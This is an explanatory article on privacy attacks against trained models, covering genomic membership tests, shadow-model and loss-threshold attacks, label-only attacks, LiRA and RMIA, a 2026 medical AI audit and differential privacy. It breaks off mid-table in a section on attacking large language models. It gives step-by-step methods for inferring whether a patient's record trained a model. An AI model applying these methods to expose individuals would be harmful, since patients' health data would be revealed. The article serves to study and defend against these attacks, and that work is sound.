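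People's DNA differs at millions of single-letter positions called SNPs, most of which come in two variants. To find the genetic causes of a disease, researchers compare how common each variant is in patients and in healthy people. Many published these frequencies in full, assuming that an average over hundreds of people concealed each individual.

Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, showed that it did not. Their test needs a person's genome, the study's frequencies and the frequencies in a reference population of similar ancestry. At each position it computes

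D = |Y − P| − |Y − M|

Here Y is the share of the person's two copies that are variant A (0, 0.5 or 1), P is the variant's frequency in the reference population and M is its frequency in the study. D is positive when the person resembles the study's participants more than the reference population.

Suppose 30% of copies in the population are variant A. In a study of 1,000 people, one participant with two copies of A raises the expected frequency to 30.07%, which gives a D of 0.0007. Chance moves the frequency by much more. But a participant's DNA shifts the study's average towards their own genotype at every position, so over hundreds of thousands of positions these shifts add up while the chance differences mostly cancel. The test divides the average D by its standard error, and a result well above zero suggests that the person took part.

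In simulations, 10,000 to 50,000 positions were enough to detect someone who had contributed as little as 0.1% of the DNA in a mixture. Homer and colleagues also mixed DNA from known people in the laboratory. They identified every contributor to the mixtures of more than 40 people without a false positive, though in two-person mixtures some contributors' relatives also tested positive. The same arithmetic also works on a published table of frequencies.

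On 25 August 2008, four days before the paper came out, the US National Institutes of Health removed such tables from its public databases. Researchers now had to apply for access and promise confidentiality, according to an NIH fact sheet (2008). Open Access News (2008) quoted a Nature report that scientists in the field thought the restrictions were premature and would impede research.

Ten years later the agency reversed most of the policy. *Protecting Participants, Empowering Researchers* (Green, 2018) announced unrestricted access to summary results from most of the studies the agency supports, though studies with particular privacy concerns stayed restricted. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that by then the agency knew of no case of anyone matching a person to a study this way, apart from researchers demonstrating that it could be done. This is somewhat reassuring,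 although a successful attacker would have had little reason to reveal the match.

### Shadow models on Google's and Amazon's services

Customers of Google Prediction API and Amazon ML uploaded a table of records, and the service trained a model that they could query through an endpoint. Each answer listed a probability for every possible class. Google's customers could not see the model's type or change its settings.

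An attacker who queries such a model doesn't know what its answers look like for members, because they don't know who the members are. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, got round this by building imitations whose members they did know. They called these shadow models, and they are an early form of the reference models used in later attacks. The attack has five steps:

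1. Collect records similar to the target model's training data, and hold some of them back.
2. Upload the rest to the same service to train a shadow model, then repeat with other selections. Shokri and colleagues trained 10 shadow models for their hospital data and 20 for their shopping data.
3. Query each shadow model with its own training records and with an equal number of held-back records, and label the answers "in" or "out".
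4. Train a classifier, called the attack model, to tell the "in" answers from the "out" answers. Each class the target can predict gets its own attack model, because answers vary by class.
5. Query the target model with the record of interest and give its answer to the attack model.

The researchers also trained the target models, using datasets available for research, so they could check whether each guess about membership was correct. The Texas data covered 67,330 hospital stays between 2006 and 2009, and the model predicted a patient's main procedure from details such as diagnosis, age and cause of injury. The shopping data recorded which of 600 products each customer had bought, and the model sorted customers by shopping style. The location data came from people in Bangkok who had shared their whereabouts on the social network Foursquare.

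Each test used equal numbers of members and non-members, so guessing would give a precision of 50%. These were the results for the models that Google's service trained:

| Dataset | Classes | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy on new data | Attack precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 2 | 84.8% | 84.2% | 50.3% |
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 98.4% | 92.8% | 51.7% |
| Shopping | 2 | 99.9% | 98.4% | 50.5% |
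| Shopping | 20 | 100% | 78.1% | 59.0% |
| Shopping | 100 | 99.9% | 65.9% | 93.5% |
| Locations | 30 | 100% | 67.3% | 67.8% |
| Texas hospital stays | 100 | 66.8% | 51.7% | 65.7% |

The attack failed on the census data but worked very well on the shopping data with 100 styles, where it also found nearly all the training set members. On those shopping records, its median precision across the classes was 94% against Google's model and 74% against one trained with Amazon's default settings. Precision on the hospital data varied widely by procedure, exceeding 85% for more than 20 of the 100 procedures.

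These figures depend on half the candidates being members. If only one in ten were, then by the precision formula given earlier, about 62% of the attack's "member" verdicts would be correct on the shopping data and about 18% on the hospital data. The experiment showed that commercial models leaked membership, but an attacker testing Texas patients at random would usually have been wrong when the attack labelled one a member.

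The attacker could train the shadow models on invented records. In one test on the shopping data, Shokri and colleagues started from random records and kept the changes that raised the target model's confidence. They needed an average of 156 queries for each invented record, or about 4.7 million for the 30,000 they made. The attack had a precision of 90%, though it found only 53% of members. *ML-Leaks* (2018) later reduced the work with attacks that needed only one shadow model.

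### Overfitting and the loss threshold

A model overfits when it performs much better on its training data than on new data. The table suggests that overfitting helps the attack, and Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues proved a direct connection in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017). They scored an attack by its advantage, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack. Their simplest attack calls a record a member whenever the model classifies it correctly. This attack's advantage equals the model's accuracy on training data minus its accuracy on new data.

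Suppose a hospital's readmission model predicts correctly for 95% of the patients in its training data and 75% of other patients. Someone tries the attack on 1,000 patients from each group.

| | Model right, so attack says "member" | Model wrong, so attack says "non-member" |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 members | 950 | 50 |
| 1,000 non-members | 750 | 250 |

The advantage is 0.95 − 0.75 = 0.20, the same as the accuracy gap. The attack is right 1,200 times out of 2,000, or 60%. It needs one query per patient and no shadow models, and it works on any model with such a gap. But it also flags three-quarters of the non-members, so a positive result is weak evidence about any one patient.

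Yeom and colleagues also tested the simple loss threshold. They set it at the average loss on the training data, which developers often publish. If that average is 0.20 and the model gives a patient's actual outcome a confidence of 0.95, the loss is 0.05 and the attack classifies the patient as a member of the training data. With a confidence of 0.60, the loss is 0.51, so the attack classifies the patient as a non-member.

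Yeom and colleagues compared this attack with the published results for shadow models. On small photographs in 100 categories, its precision was 87%, against more than 99% for shadow models. With ten categories it was 69%, against 72–74%, and on handwritten digits both attacks were close to guessing. The attack thus achieved much of the precision of shadow models with a single query instead of dozens of imitation models. It applies the same threshold to easy and hard records, a weakness that later likelihood-ratio attacks, such as the one by Carlini and colleagues, corrected.

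### Leaks without overfitting

A large accuracy gap is enough to make an attack possible, but it isn't necessary. Yeom and colleagues showed this with a training program rigged to leak membership. It uses secret keys to turn each training record into several nonsense inputs with nonsense labels, and adds these to the training data. Anyone with the keys can transform a candidate record the same way, query the model with the resulting inputs and check for the expected labels. If they all appear, the record was almost certainly in the training data.

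On sufficiently large image classifiers, this attack had an advantage of at least 0.9. It worked even on handwritten digits, where the accuracy gap was below two percentage points, too small to alert a developer who looked only at the gap. The attack lowered the models' accuracy by between 1.4 and 4.7 points. Yeom and colleagues suggested that such a program could reach its victims through a third-party library, the route the LiteLLM attackers used to steal keys.

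Ordinary models also break the rule that a larger gap between training and test accuracy means more leakage. In Shokri and colleagues' tests on shopping data, one Amazon model had a gap of about 50 percentage points and Google's had a gap of 34, yet Google's leaked more. The type of model evidently mattered as well.

*Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) found another exception in data augmentation, the common practice of training on altered copies of each image. Training on slightly shifted copies raised one model's accuracy on new images from 49.7% to 58.7% and narrowed the gap between its accuracy on training images and new ones. Yet an attack that queried the model with the same shifted copies became more accurate, because the model had learned those copies too. The paper also found that attacks were always more accurate when aimed at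 unusual records. The average gap can be small even when a model overfits to a few people with rare conditions.

### Hiding the confidence scores

The obvious defence against an attack that relies on confidence scores is to return fewer scores or round them. Shokri and colleagues tested both options on neural networks they had trained themselves on the Texas hospital data. They compared these defences with regularisation, which discourages overfitting by penalising large parameters during training.

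| Defence | Model's accuracy on new patients | Attack's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 83% |
| Scores for the top three classes only | 55% | 83% |
| Scores rounded to one decimal place | 55% | 81% |
| Predicted label only, no scores | 55% | 73% |
| Moderate regularisation | 56% | 66% |
| Strong regularisation | 35% | 52% |

Rounding the scores barely helped. Even when the model returned only a label, the attack's accuracy stayed well above the 50% expected from guessing, because the model still made more mistakes on non-members. Moderate regularisation protected patients better than returning only labels did, without reducing the model's accuracy, but strong regularisation made the model much less accurate.

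Other researchers proposed MemGuard, a defence that alters the scores to mislead an attacker but leaves the predicted label unchanged. When Choquette-Choo and colleagues tested its strongest version on the Texas data, the standard attack's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 50.0%, no better than guessing. But an attacker who ignored the scores and called every correctly classified patient a member was still right 73.9% of the time. MemGuard's developers had tested it only against attacks that still relied on the scores.

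Choquette-Choo and colleagues then built a stronger attack that uses only labels, and it was right 80.3% of the time with or without MemGuard. The attacker changes a record slightly, requests the label again and repeats this thousands of times. With Elena Marsh's record, the attacker would flip a few random yes-or-no fields in each copy and count how often the predicted procedure stayed the same. The prediction tends to stay the same more often for members.

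The method works because a record's confidence score is related to its distance from the decision boundary, the line at which the predicted label changes. In logistic regression, a simple model with two classes, the relation is exact:

distance = ln(p / (1 − p)) / ‖w‖

where p is the confidence in the predicted class and ‖w‖ is the overall size of the model's weights. An attacker who measures the distance by finding the smallest change that flips the label has in effect recovered the hidden score. Large neural networks don't follow the formula exactly, but on small photographs the distance worked about as well as the scores themselves. That took around 2,500 queries per image, for about 25 cents at the prices of the time. The Texas attack took 10,000 queries per patient. A service could limit queries, but an attacker could spread them over several accounts.

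The result refutes the claim that hiding scores prevents membership inference, but it doesn't show that labels are enough to identify particular people reliably. *OSLO* (2024), a later paper on label-only attacks, noted that earlier ones needed many queries and struggled to find members at low false-positive rates. Choquette-Choo and colleagues also measured average accuracy, mostly on small training sets that produced heavily overfitted models.

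Only two of the defences tested, differential privacy and strong regularisation, consistently reduced the leak, and both made the models less accurate. Weakening differential privacy until a model was as accurate as an undefended one raised ε above 100, where the formal guarantee means almost nothing. The best compromise was to take a model already trained on other, non-private data and fine-tune it with differential privacy.

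### Model inversion

Before anyone tested membership inference on these services, another research group used a medical model to guess patients' genes. Their method, model inversion, is a form of attribute inference that works backwards from a model's output to a missing input.

In *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (2014), Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues studied a model that predicts a patient's dose of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The right dose can differ tenfold between patients and depends partly on a gene called VKORC1, which has three possible combinations of variants. An attacker who knows a patient's dose, age, height, weight and race can run the model with each combination and guess the one whose predicted dose best fits the real dose, allowing for how common each combination is. This guess was right up to 58% of the time, compared with 36% without the model.

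Differential privacy stopped the attack when ε was 1 or less. But in simulated clinical trials, models with ε of 5 or less gave such poor doses that the risk of death and other bad outcomes rose by up to 26% compared with ordinary fixed dosing. None of the privacy settings tested was both safe for patients and effective against the attack.

Shokri and colleagues objected that the attack mostly recovers a general medical fact, like the link between smoking and cancer in Dwork's example, and that a useful dosing model has to contain this fact. *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, written by privacy and cryptography experts during a 2021 dispute over the US census, takes the same position.

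The warfarin results mostly support the objection. The attack was only about 4 percentage points more accurate for patients in the training data than for others, and only that difference counts as a leak by the test used here. Yeom and colleagues used the same comparison in their definition of attribute inference. In their tests on the warfarin data, the advantage on members grew as the models overfitted more, so the models did leak some information about individuals. None of their attacks on Netflix film ratings could effectively infer whether someone had rated a particular film.

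The objection is weaker for face recognition. *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, 2015) extended the method to models that return confidence scores. The attacker searches for an image that a face-recognition model assigns to a chosen person with the highest possible confidence. The result resembles an average of that person's training photographs, and someone who knows the person may recognise the face. This works because each class contains only one person. When Shokri and colleagues tried the same method on a model that sorted pictures into classes such as aeroplanes, cats and trucks, it produced coloured blurs that matched no training image.

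## Patients in medical AI models: the 2026 audit of individual risk

Researchers have usually measured the success of membership attacks across a whole dataset, which is a poor guide to the risk to any one person. In *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, published in *Nature* in June 2026, Knolle, Menten and colleagues measured that risk separately for each patient in seven clinical datasets. They used two attacks that set a separate standard for each record. On average the attacks did little better than guessing, but they succeeded almost every time against a small number of patients.

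### Comparing a record with itself

A single loss threshold does not adjust for how difficult each record is, so it tends to label a clear-cut chest X-ray a member and an X-ray of a rare condition a non-member, whether or not the model was trained on them.

The likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, from Carlini and colleagues, works out what confidence to expect for each record. To find out whether Elena Marsh's record was in the training data of a readmission model, an attacker would:

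1. Train many reference models (the shadow models of the earlier attacks) on random selections of similar patients, with Elena's record in half of the selections.
2. Query each reference model with her record, note its confidence p in her actual outcome, and convert p to a logit, ln(p / (1 − p)). Confidences crowd together near 0 and 1, but their logits roughly follow a normal distribution, or bell curve.
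3. Calculate the mean and standard deviation of the logits from the models that had her record, and do the same for the models that did not. This gives an "in" curve and an "out" curve.
4. Query the target model with her record and divide the height of the "in" curve at the resulting logit by the height of the "out" curve.

Suppose the logits average 3 with Elena's record and 1 without it, and both standard deviations are 1. If the target model gives her outcome a confidence of 0.95, the logit is 2.94, which is about 6.6 times as likely on the "in" curve as on the "out" curve. For a patient with a routine illness, the two averages might be 3.2 and 3.0, and the same confidence would be almost no evidence either way.

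If the curves are accurate, no other test of the same logit can find more members at the same false-positive rate, by a theorem of the statisticians Neyman and Pearson. On small photographs in ten categories, LiRA found 8.4% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 0.3% for the attack by Shokri and colleagues. Their overall accuracies were much closer, at 64% and 60%.

LiRA needed 256 reference models for that result. An attacker can reuse them for many targets by putting each target's record in half of the training sets, but must train new models for any target added later. An "offline" version avoids this by using only models trained without the target's record and testing whether the target model is unusually confident on that record compared with them. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, its true-positive rate was at most 20% lower.

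### One or two reference models instead of hundreds

An attacker with only one or two reference models can't estimate a bell curve for each record. *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* (Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri, 2023) introduced the robust membership inference attack (RMIA), which instead compares the target's record with other people's.

For each record, the attacker divides the target model's confidence by the average confidence of the reference models. If the target model gives Elena's outcome 0.90 and the reference models average 0.60, her ratio is 1.5. Another patient, with 0.80 and 0.75, has a ratio of 1.07, so Elena's record wins that comparison. The attacker compares her record with those of hundreds or thousands of other patients, and her score is the share of comparisons it wins, in some versions by a set margin. Without a margin, an attacker who flags only records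 that win at least 99% of their comparisons should wrongly flag about 1% of non-members. The attacker doesn't need to know which of the other patients were members.

With one reference model, RMIA reached an AUC of 0.69 on the ten-category photographs, compared with 0.53 for offline LiRA. With 254 reference models, RMIA and the full version of LiRA both reached 0.72, so RMIA's advantage is mainly that it needs less computation. The gap with one reference model may be somewhat exaggerated, because Zarifzadeh and colleagues ran the published LiRA code and got much weaker offline results than Carlini and colleagues had reported.

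### Auditing seven clinical datasets

Knolle and colleagues trained 200 target models for each dataset. They trained each model on all the records from a random half of the patients and none from the other half. Each record was therefore in the training data of about 100 models and absent from that of about 100 others.

| Dataset | Contents | Records | Patients | Diagnostic AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
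| CheXpert | Chest X-rays | 224,313 | 64,539 | 0.89 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Chest X-rays | 377,110 | 65,379 | 0.85 |
| EMBED | Mammograms | 360,159 | 19,429 | 0.94 |
| FairVision | Images of the retina | 28,542 | 28,542 | 0.82 |
| Fitzpatrick 17k | Photographs of skin conditions | 16,523 | Unknown | 0.87 |
| PTB-XL | Electrocardiograms | 21,799 | 18,869 | 0.92 |
| MIMIC-IV-ED | Emergency department records | 418,007 | 201,213 | 0.82 |

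The last column measures how well a model performs its medical task on new data, such as ranking patients with pneumonia above patients without it. These results were within a few percentage points of published ones. Knolle and colleagues also tried to limit overfitting by keeping the version of each model that did best on new data. This addresses part of Jebreel and colleagues' criticism of earlier attack experiments.

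The two bell curves also give a measure of how exposed a single record is:

AUC = Φ((μ_in − μ_out) / √(σ_in² + σ_out²))

Here μ and σ are the means and standard deviations of the logits from models trained with the record ("in") and without it ("out"). Φ(x) is the probability that a value from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below x. In Elena's case, the means are 3 and 1 and both standard deviations are 1, so the value inside Φ is 2/√2, or about 1.41, and the AUC is about 0.92. If someone picked at random one model trained with her record and one trained without it, the first would be more confident about her about 92% of the time. The two means correspond to confidences of about 0.95 and 0.73.

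The audit calculates an AUC for each record by comparing different models on that record, whereas the usual AUC compares records on a single model. A patient's score is the highest AUC among their records, because recognising any one of them reveals that the patient's data were used.

In every dataset, a few patients had very high scores, while the standard measure, taken over all records together, stayed close to guessing. So few patients hardly change the average, as in the earlier example of an attack that exposes 0.1% of people. Measuring the overall true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, as Carlini and colleagues recommended, did not reveal the problem either. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) had already shown the same problem. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, its attack detected a particular record in up to 99.9% of the cases where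 that record was in the training data, compared with an average of 4% over all records.

"Privacy that only works on average has little meaning," Knolle told Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*.

### Larger models and sharper images

The main audit used small neural networks of about 1.5 million parameters and images of 64 × 64 pixels. Knolle and colleagues then trained larger networks on the skin photographs and counted the cases with an AUC of at least 0.95, which they call near-perfect.

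| Model | Image size in pixels | Share with an AUC of 0.95 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 64 × 64 | None |
| Larger convolutional network | 64 × 64 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Vision transformer | 64 × 64 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Same vision transformer | 128 × 128 | 1 in 10 |

The skin dataset doesn't record which photographs belong to the same person, so the audit treats each image as a separate patient, and the table counts images. One in ten would be about 1,600 images. The models in the last two rows are of the same type, so the hundredfold increase between them seems to be due more to the sharper pictures than to the number of parameters.

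On the skin photographs, the more exposed models were also better at diagnosis. Knolle and colleagues connect this to a theory that a model has to memorise some unusual examples to do well on unusual cases later. If the training data contain only one photograph of a rare tumour, the model cannot learn a general pattern and can only memorise that photograph. On the CheXpert X-rays, exposure also rose with model size, though it was lower overall. There the vision transformers carried more risk than the convolutional networks and were worse at diagnosis.

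### Who is most exposed

To see which patients face the highest risk, Knolle and colleagues compared the 1% of records with the highest AUCs in each dataset to the whole dataset. In the emergency records, patients insured by Medicaid, the US programme for people on low incomes, were 126% more common in this top 1% than in the full dataset. Black patients were 31% more common and patients with cancer 18% more common.

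The largest difference was in the mammograms. Images with a finding suspicious of cancer appeared in the top 1% almost 13 times as often as expected, which means roughly one in eight of them ranked that high. The models were trained only to rate breast density, without tumour labels. Extremely dense breasts, which are uncommon, were also over-represented, by 755%.

Small groups were generally over-represented, but group size correlated only weakly to moderately with exposure, and some comparisons showed no significant difference. Knolle and colleagues warn that the differences by race in the mammograms probably reflect differences in breast density. The top 1% is also only a ranking, so many of the records in it may still be fairly safe if attacks on the dataset mostly fail.

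### An attack on two public X-ray models

Training hundreds of models is realistic for an auditor but less so for an attacker. Knolle and colleagues therefore also tried an attack that required no model training on their part and can run on an ordinary computer. They targeted two models from TorchXRayVision, a free library for chest X-rays, one trained on CheXpert and the other on MIMIC-CXR. They used RMIA with a single reference model from the same library, trained on a third collection of X-rays.

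The membership inference test used 25,000 images from each of two datasets, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. For each model, images from its own dataset counted as members and images from the other dataset as non-members. The AUC was 0.61 for the CheXpert model and 0.65 for the MIMIC-CXR model.

These figures are hard to interpret because the members and non-members came from different hospitals. A model trained on Stanford's X-rays may be more confident about any X-ray from Stanford, including ones it wasn't trained on, so some of the attack's success could come from recognising the hospital. Knolle and colleagues reply that a real attacker would face the same mixture. That is reasonable for an attacker with X-rays from unknown hospitals, but one who knows where a patient was treated needs to separate members from non-members within that hospital, which this test did not measure. Both figures are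 also averages, so they don't show how well the attack works on the most exposed patients.

### What the attacker needs and what they learn

In the Technical University of Munich's *Study reveals privacy risks in medical AI* (2026), Georgios Kaissis, a senior author of the audit, said an attacker needs access to the target model, a data point to test (perhaps from an earlier breach), and computers running models based on similar data. The attacker needs to query the target model only once, so limiting queries would not stop an attack on one patient.

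An attacker using LiRA or RMIA also needs both the record and its correct answer, because both methods use the model's confidence in that answer. Someone who has a patient's X-ray and its diagnosis already knows a good deal about the patient's health, and learns from the attack only that this X-ray was in the training data.

What membership reveals depends on who else is in the dataset, as with Elena's HIV status. Ben Glocker, a co-author, gave Ntumba, of Imperial College London, the example of a model that uses routine blood tests to predict whether immunotherapy will work against a patient's cancer. Being in that model's training data shows that someone has cancer, which the blood test alone does not. The Munich announcement describes a scenario in which an insurer finds out years after the patient has recovered.

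Even in this example, the attack relies on knowing how the treatment turned out, and anyone who knows that already knows about the cancer. An attacker with only the blood test would have to try both outcomes and see whether the model was unusually confident about either. That might work, but the audit did not test it. Most of the datasets it tested cover broad groups, so membership would mainly reveal that someone had been to a particular hospital or had a routine scan.

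The audit also tested attackers who had only part of the input. For the emergency records, these attackers had 20 of the 64 fields, including age, sex, vital signs and common complaints such as chest pain, and the rest were set to zero. For the electrocardiograms, they had one of the 12 leads, or separate traces, that the machine records. Attacks generally became less successful, but some patients still had high scores. This makes the threat more realistic, since a relative or colleague might know most of those 20 fields.

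*An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) also treats the amount of prior knowledge as decisive. It argues that detecting membership is not by itself a privacy risk, especially if the data contain no names. Its test is whether the information that reveals a patient's membership, such as a unique diagnosis, also identifies the patient.

### How far the patient scores can be trusted

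Taking the maximum over a patient's records assumes that the attacker holds the most revealing one. An attacker with a different scan would do worse. Chance errors also bias the maximum upward. With about 100 models on each side, the AUC of a record with no real exposure has a standard error of about 0.04. The women in the mammogram dataset have an average of 18 or 19 images each, and the highest of 18 independent estimates would typically be near 0.57 even if every true value were 0.5. The real bias is probably smaller, because errors on images of the same woman tend to be correlated. It can make a safe patient look slightly exposed, but it is far too small to produce a score of 0.95.

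Reusing one pool of patients causes a larger distortion. Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) point out in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* that models trained on random halves of a fixed dataset share many examples. Their outputs therefore vary less than those of models trained on fresh samples from the population, which makes the standard deviations too small and the AUC too high.

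The simplest correction multiplies the number inside Φ by √(1 − N/N₊), where N is the size of each training set and N₊ the size of the pool. When each model uses half the pool, the factor is √0.5, or about 0.71. Elena's score falls from 0.92 to 0.84, and a score of 0.95 falls to 0.88. A record would need an uncorrected score of about 0.99 to reach 0.95 after correction. The formula can correct too much, because some of the variation comes from randomness in training, not the pool. Jälkö and colleagues saw this in tests on census data. They did not recalculate the medical audit, but it used random halves, so the number of patients above 0.95 is probably too high. The correction does not change the order of the patients, and a few would still be much more exposed than the rest.

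Even if an AUC of 0.95 is accurate, it is less decisive than "near-perfect" suggests. If the two bell curves are equally wide, an attacker who accepts a false-positive rate of 1% will detect the record in half of the models that contain it, and one who accepts 0.1% will detect it in about 22%. By the precision formula given earlier, a positive result at the 1% rate is right about 85% of the time if the patient had a one-in-ten chance of being a member beforehand, but only about 5% of the time if that chance was one in a thousand.

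Reproducing the whole audit would take about 900 hours on one high-end graphics processor, which a large hospital or a company selling diagnostic software could afford. Auditing much larger models would cost more. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that LiRA's success is strongly related to the ratio between a model's loss on new data and its loss on training data. A developer can use this ratio as a warning sign that takes less computation, because calculating it doesn't require running an attack. But the ratio is one number for the whole model, so it doesn't identify which patients are exposed.

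### Training with differential privacy

The defence that Knolle and colleagues favour is to train the model with differential privacy. The standard method changes how training uses each record:

1. Choose a random batch of records.
2. For each record, calculate the gradient, a list of numbers that shows how to adjust every parameter to reduce the loss on that record.
3. Clip the gradient. If its overall length is above a fixed limit, shrink it to the limit. With a limit of 1, the gradient (3, 4), whose length is 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).
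4. Add up the clipped gradients, add random noise to each number in the total, and use the result to adjust the parameters.
5. Add the privacy cost of this step to a running total, and stop training before the total exceeds the chosen ε.

Suppose 500 records in a batch each push a parameter up by 0.5. The total is 250, and noise with a standard deviation of 1 hardly affects it. A push from only one record can't exceed 1, so it is easily lost in the noise. The model can still learn what many patients have in common, but it can't easily learn anything peculiar to one of them. This method adds noise to the adjustments, not to the training data, though some news accounts describe the noise as a change to the data.

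With this guarantee and a negligible δ, the highest AUC that any attack can reach on a record is

e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

At ε = 1 this is 0.73, so no attack could reach the 0.92 in Elena's example. At ε = 3 it is 0.95. A developer who chooses a larger ε may still get good protection in practice, but the formula no longer rules out a near-perfect attack. Knolle and colleagues calculated their own limits from the kind of noise they used.

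The researchers trained models with different values of ε on the electrocardiograms and the mammograms. Smaller values lowered the patients' scores, as expected, and in most cases the scores stayed within the calculated limit. At ε = 1, though, some patients' scores exceeded the limit.

### Several records from one patient

The mathematics had not failed. The limit applied to single records, and many of the patients had contributed several. If a patient has two electrocardiograms in the dataset, the training clips each one separately, and together they can push the model up to twice as far. In the worst case the ε values add up:

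| Records from one patient | ε for each record | ε for the patient | Highest possible AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 0.99 |

For a woman with 18 mammograms, the formal limit is almost 1. Her actual exposure may be far lower, but scans of the same person are often similar, so their gradients tend to point in the same direction.

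The remedy is patient-level privacy, which limits the combined influence of all of a patient's records. A developer can clip a patient's combined gradient or keep only one record per patient.

In September 2026, Knolle, Menten and colleagues compared the two kinds of guarantee in *Memorisation bias in medical AI*. They found that having a patient's old records in the training data can change a model's predictions when the same patient comes back, in some cases more than 25 years later. The study involved no attacker. In the emergency records, 2.25% of predictions on later visits changed significantly with a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, and 0.12% with a neural network.

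In simulations, patients who returned with a new condition were more likely to get a false all-clear from models trained on their earlier, healthier records. The number of missed diagnoses was modest, even though the researchers had deliberately included extra cases like these. Still, patients can be harmed this way without anyone attacking the model, and removing names from the data makes it harder to tell who is at risk.

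A substantial share of later records still showed the effect under record-level privacy at ε = 1, the strongest setting tested, but it almost disappeared under patient-level privacy. In one of two large electrocardiogram collections, patient-level privacy left at most two later records affected at any setting, and in the other it left none, even at ε = 1,000, where the formal guarantee provides no meaningful protection. Duplicate entries for one person or close similarities between relatives could still weaken the protection.

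### The cost in diagnostic accuracy

The September study also found that diagnostic performance on new patients fell as privacy became stricter. Because they had limited computing power, the researchers ran these tests on a model with 1.9 million parameters, instead of the 14 million in their main experiments. The Munich announcement's claim that differential privacy does "not affect the model's calculations" is too optimistic.

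However, the study probably overstates how much patient-level privacy reduces performance. To achieve it, the researchers kept only each patient's latest record, and a model trained on fewer examples would have done worse even without the noise. Methods that keep every record and limit each patient's total influence should lose less. In the *Nature* audit, the researchers had tuned the private models only at ε = 100, so models with stricter settings could probably have done better too. They cite earlier work, including *Reconciling privacy and accuracy in AI for medical imaging* by Ziller, Mueller and colleagues, as evidence that a model can have a strong privacy guarantee and lose very little accuracy.

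Larger datasets allow larger batches, in which the same noise is small relative to the sum of the gradients. A national screening programme can therefore have stronger privacy than a clinic with 2,000 patients for the same loss of accuracy. Rare diseases remain difficult at any dataset size. If only two patients have a condition, the method suppresses what the model could learn from them about the condition, much as it suppresses their private details. The resulting loss of accuracy could do more harm than the attack the method prevents, as the simulated warfarin trials showed.

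Knolle told Physics World that hospitals and clinics have not widely adopted differential privacy. The audit also recommends strict control over who can query a model. This does not reduce accuracy and is probably the better first step for a model used inside one hospital, but it is too late to restrict models like the two X-ray ones, which anyone can already download.

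## Membership inference on large language models

Knolle and colleagues could train 200 models for each medical dataset because most of those models had only a few million parameters. Large language models have billions, and few research groups can afford to train even one, so researchers looked for membership tests that needed less computation. Several seemed to work well, but other researchers cast doubt on those results after examining the texts used to evaluate the tests.

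### Why language models are harder to attack

Many of the models in earlier attacks were trained on the same data ten times or more. Developers usually train a language model on its text about once, so a single page has little influence among billions of others. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested the effect of repetition by attacking models trained for different numbers of passes. The attacks improved steadily with each additional pass.

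Ordinary text also repeats itself, so non-members can closely resemble members. Duan and colleagues measured this in the Pile, a large public collection of training text. They took passages that were not in its training portion and searched that portion for every run of seven words. On average, they found 32.5% of the runs from Wikipedia passages and 76.9% of those from computer code. A discharge letter built from a hospital's standard template would overlap with other letters in the same way. When the researchers changed a few words of a member, the attacks classified the result as a non-member with high confidence, even though a letter edited this way could reveal just as much about a patient.

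The strongest attacks, LiRA and RMIA, also need reference models trained on similar text that mostly excludes the target model's training data. Such models are hard to find ready-made, because most developers collect the same public web pages.

### Cheap scores

Duan and colleagues tested five scores that require no training. The simplest is the loss itself, as in the earlier threshold attacks. The other four are meant to adjust for text that any model would predict easily. One divides the loss by the passage's compressed size, and another compares the loss with that of slightly altered copies.

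Min-K% averages the loss over the k% of tokens to which the model gave the lowest probability. The idea is that a text the model was not trained on tends to contain a few words with very low probability. Suppose a letter mentions psittacosis, a rare lung infection caught from parrots. In a stretch of five tokens, the model gives four ordinary tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, and gives "psittacosis" (treated here as one token) 0.01. The average loss is 1.20. Min-20%, which keeps only the least likely of the five tokens, is 4.61. If training on the letter raises the probability of "psittacosis" to 0.05, the average loss falls to 0.87 and Min-20% falls to 3.00.

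The fifth score is the target model's loss on a passage minus a second model's loss on the same passage. If the target's loss is 0.87 and the second model's is 1.20, easy wording alone does not explain the target's low loss.

The researchers tested these scores on Pythia, a family of open models with up to 12 billion parameters, trained on the Pile. They took members from the Pile's training set and non-members from its test set. On Wikipedia text, the AUC on the largest model was 0.516 for the loss, 0.517 for Min-K% and 0.579 for comparison with a second model. No score had an AUC above 0.6 except on computer code, where some reached about 0.7.

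### Blind baselines

Earlier papers had reported AUCs of around 0.8. In *SoK*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) counted more than ten new attacks on language models within a few months, and noted that the attacks lacked the randomly assigned records used in traditional membership tests. Researchers often had no text that the model's developer had randomly held back, so they used older documents as members and documents written after the model's training as non-members.

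To see the flaw, suppose someone tests an attack on 100 hospital letters from 2019, which were in a model's training data, and 100 from 2024, which were not. Without using the model, they could classify a letter as a member if the latest date in it is before 2020. This rule misses ten of the older letters because they contain no date. It wrongly flags three of the newer ones because the only date in them is that of an operation years earlier.

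| How the tester chose the letters | Members flagged | Non-members flagged |
|---|---|---|
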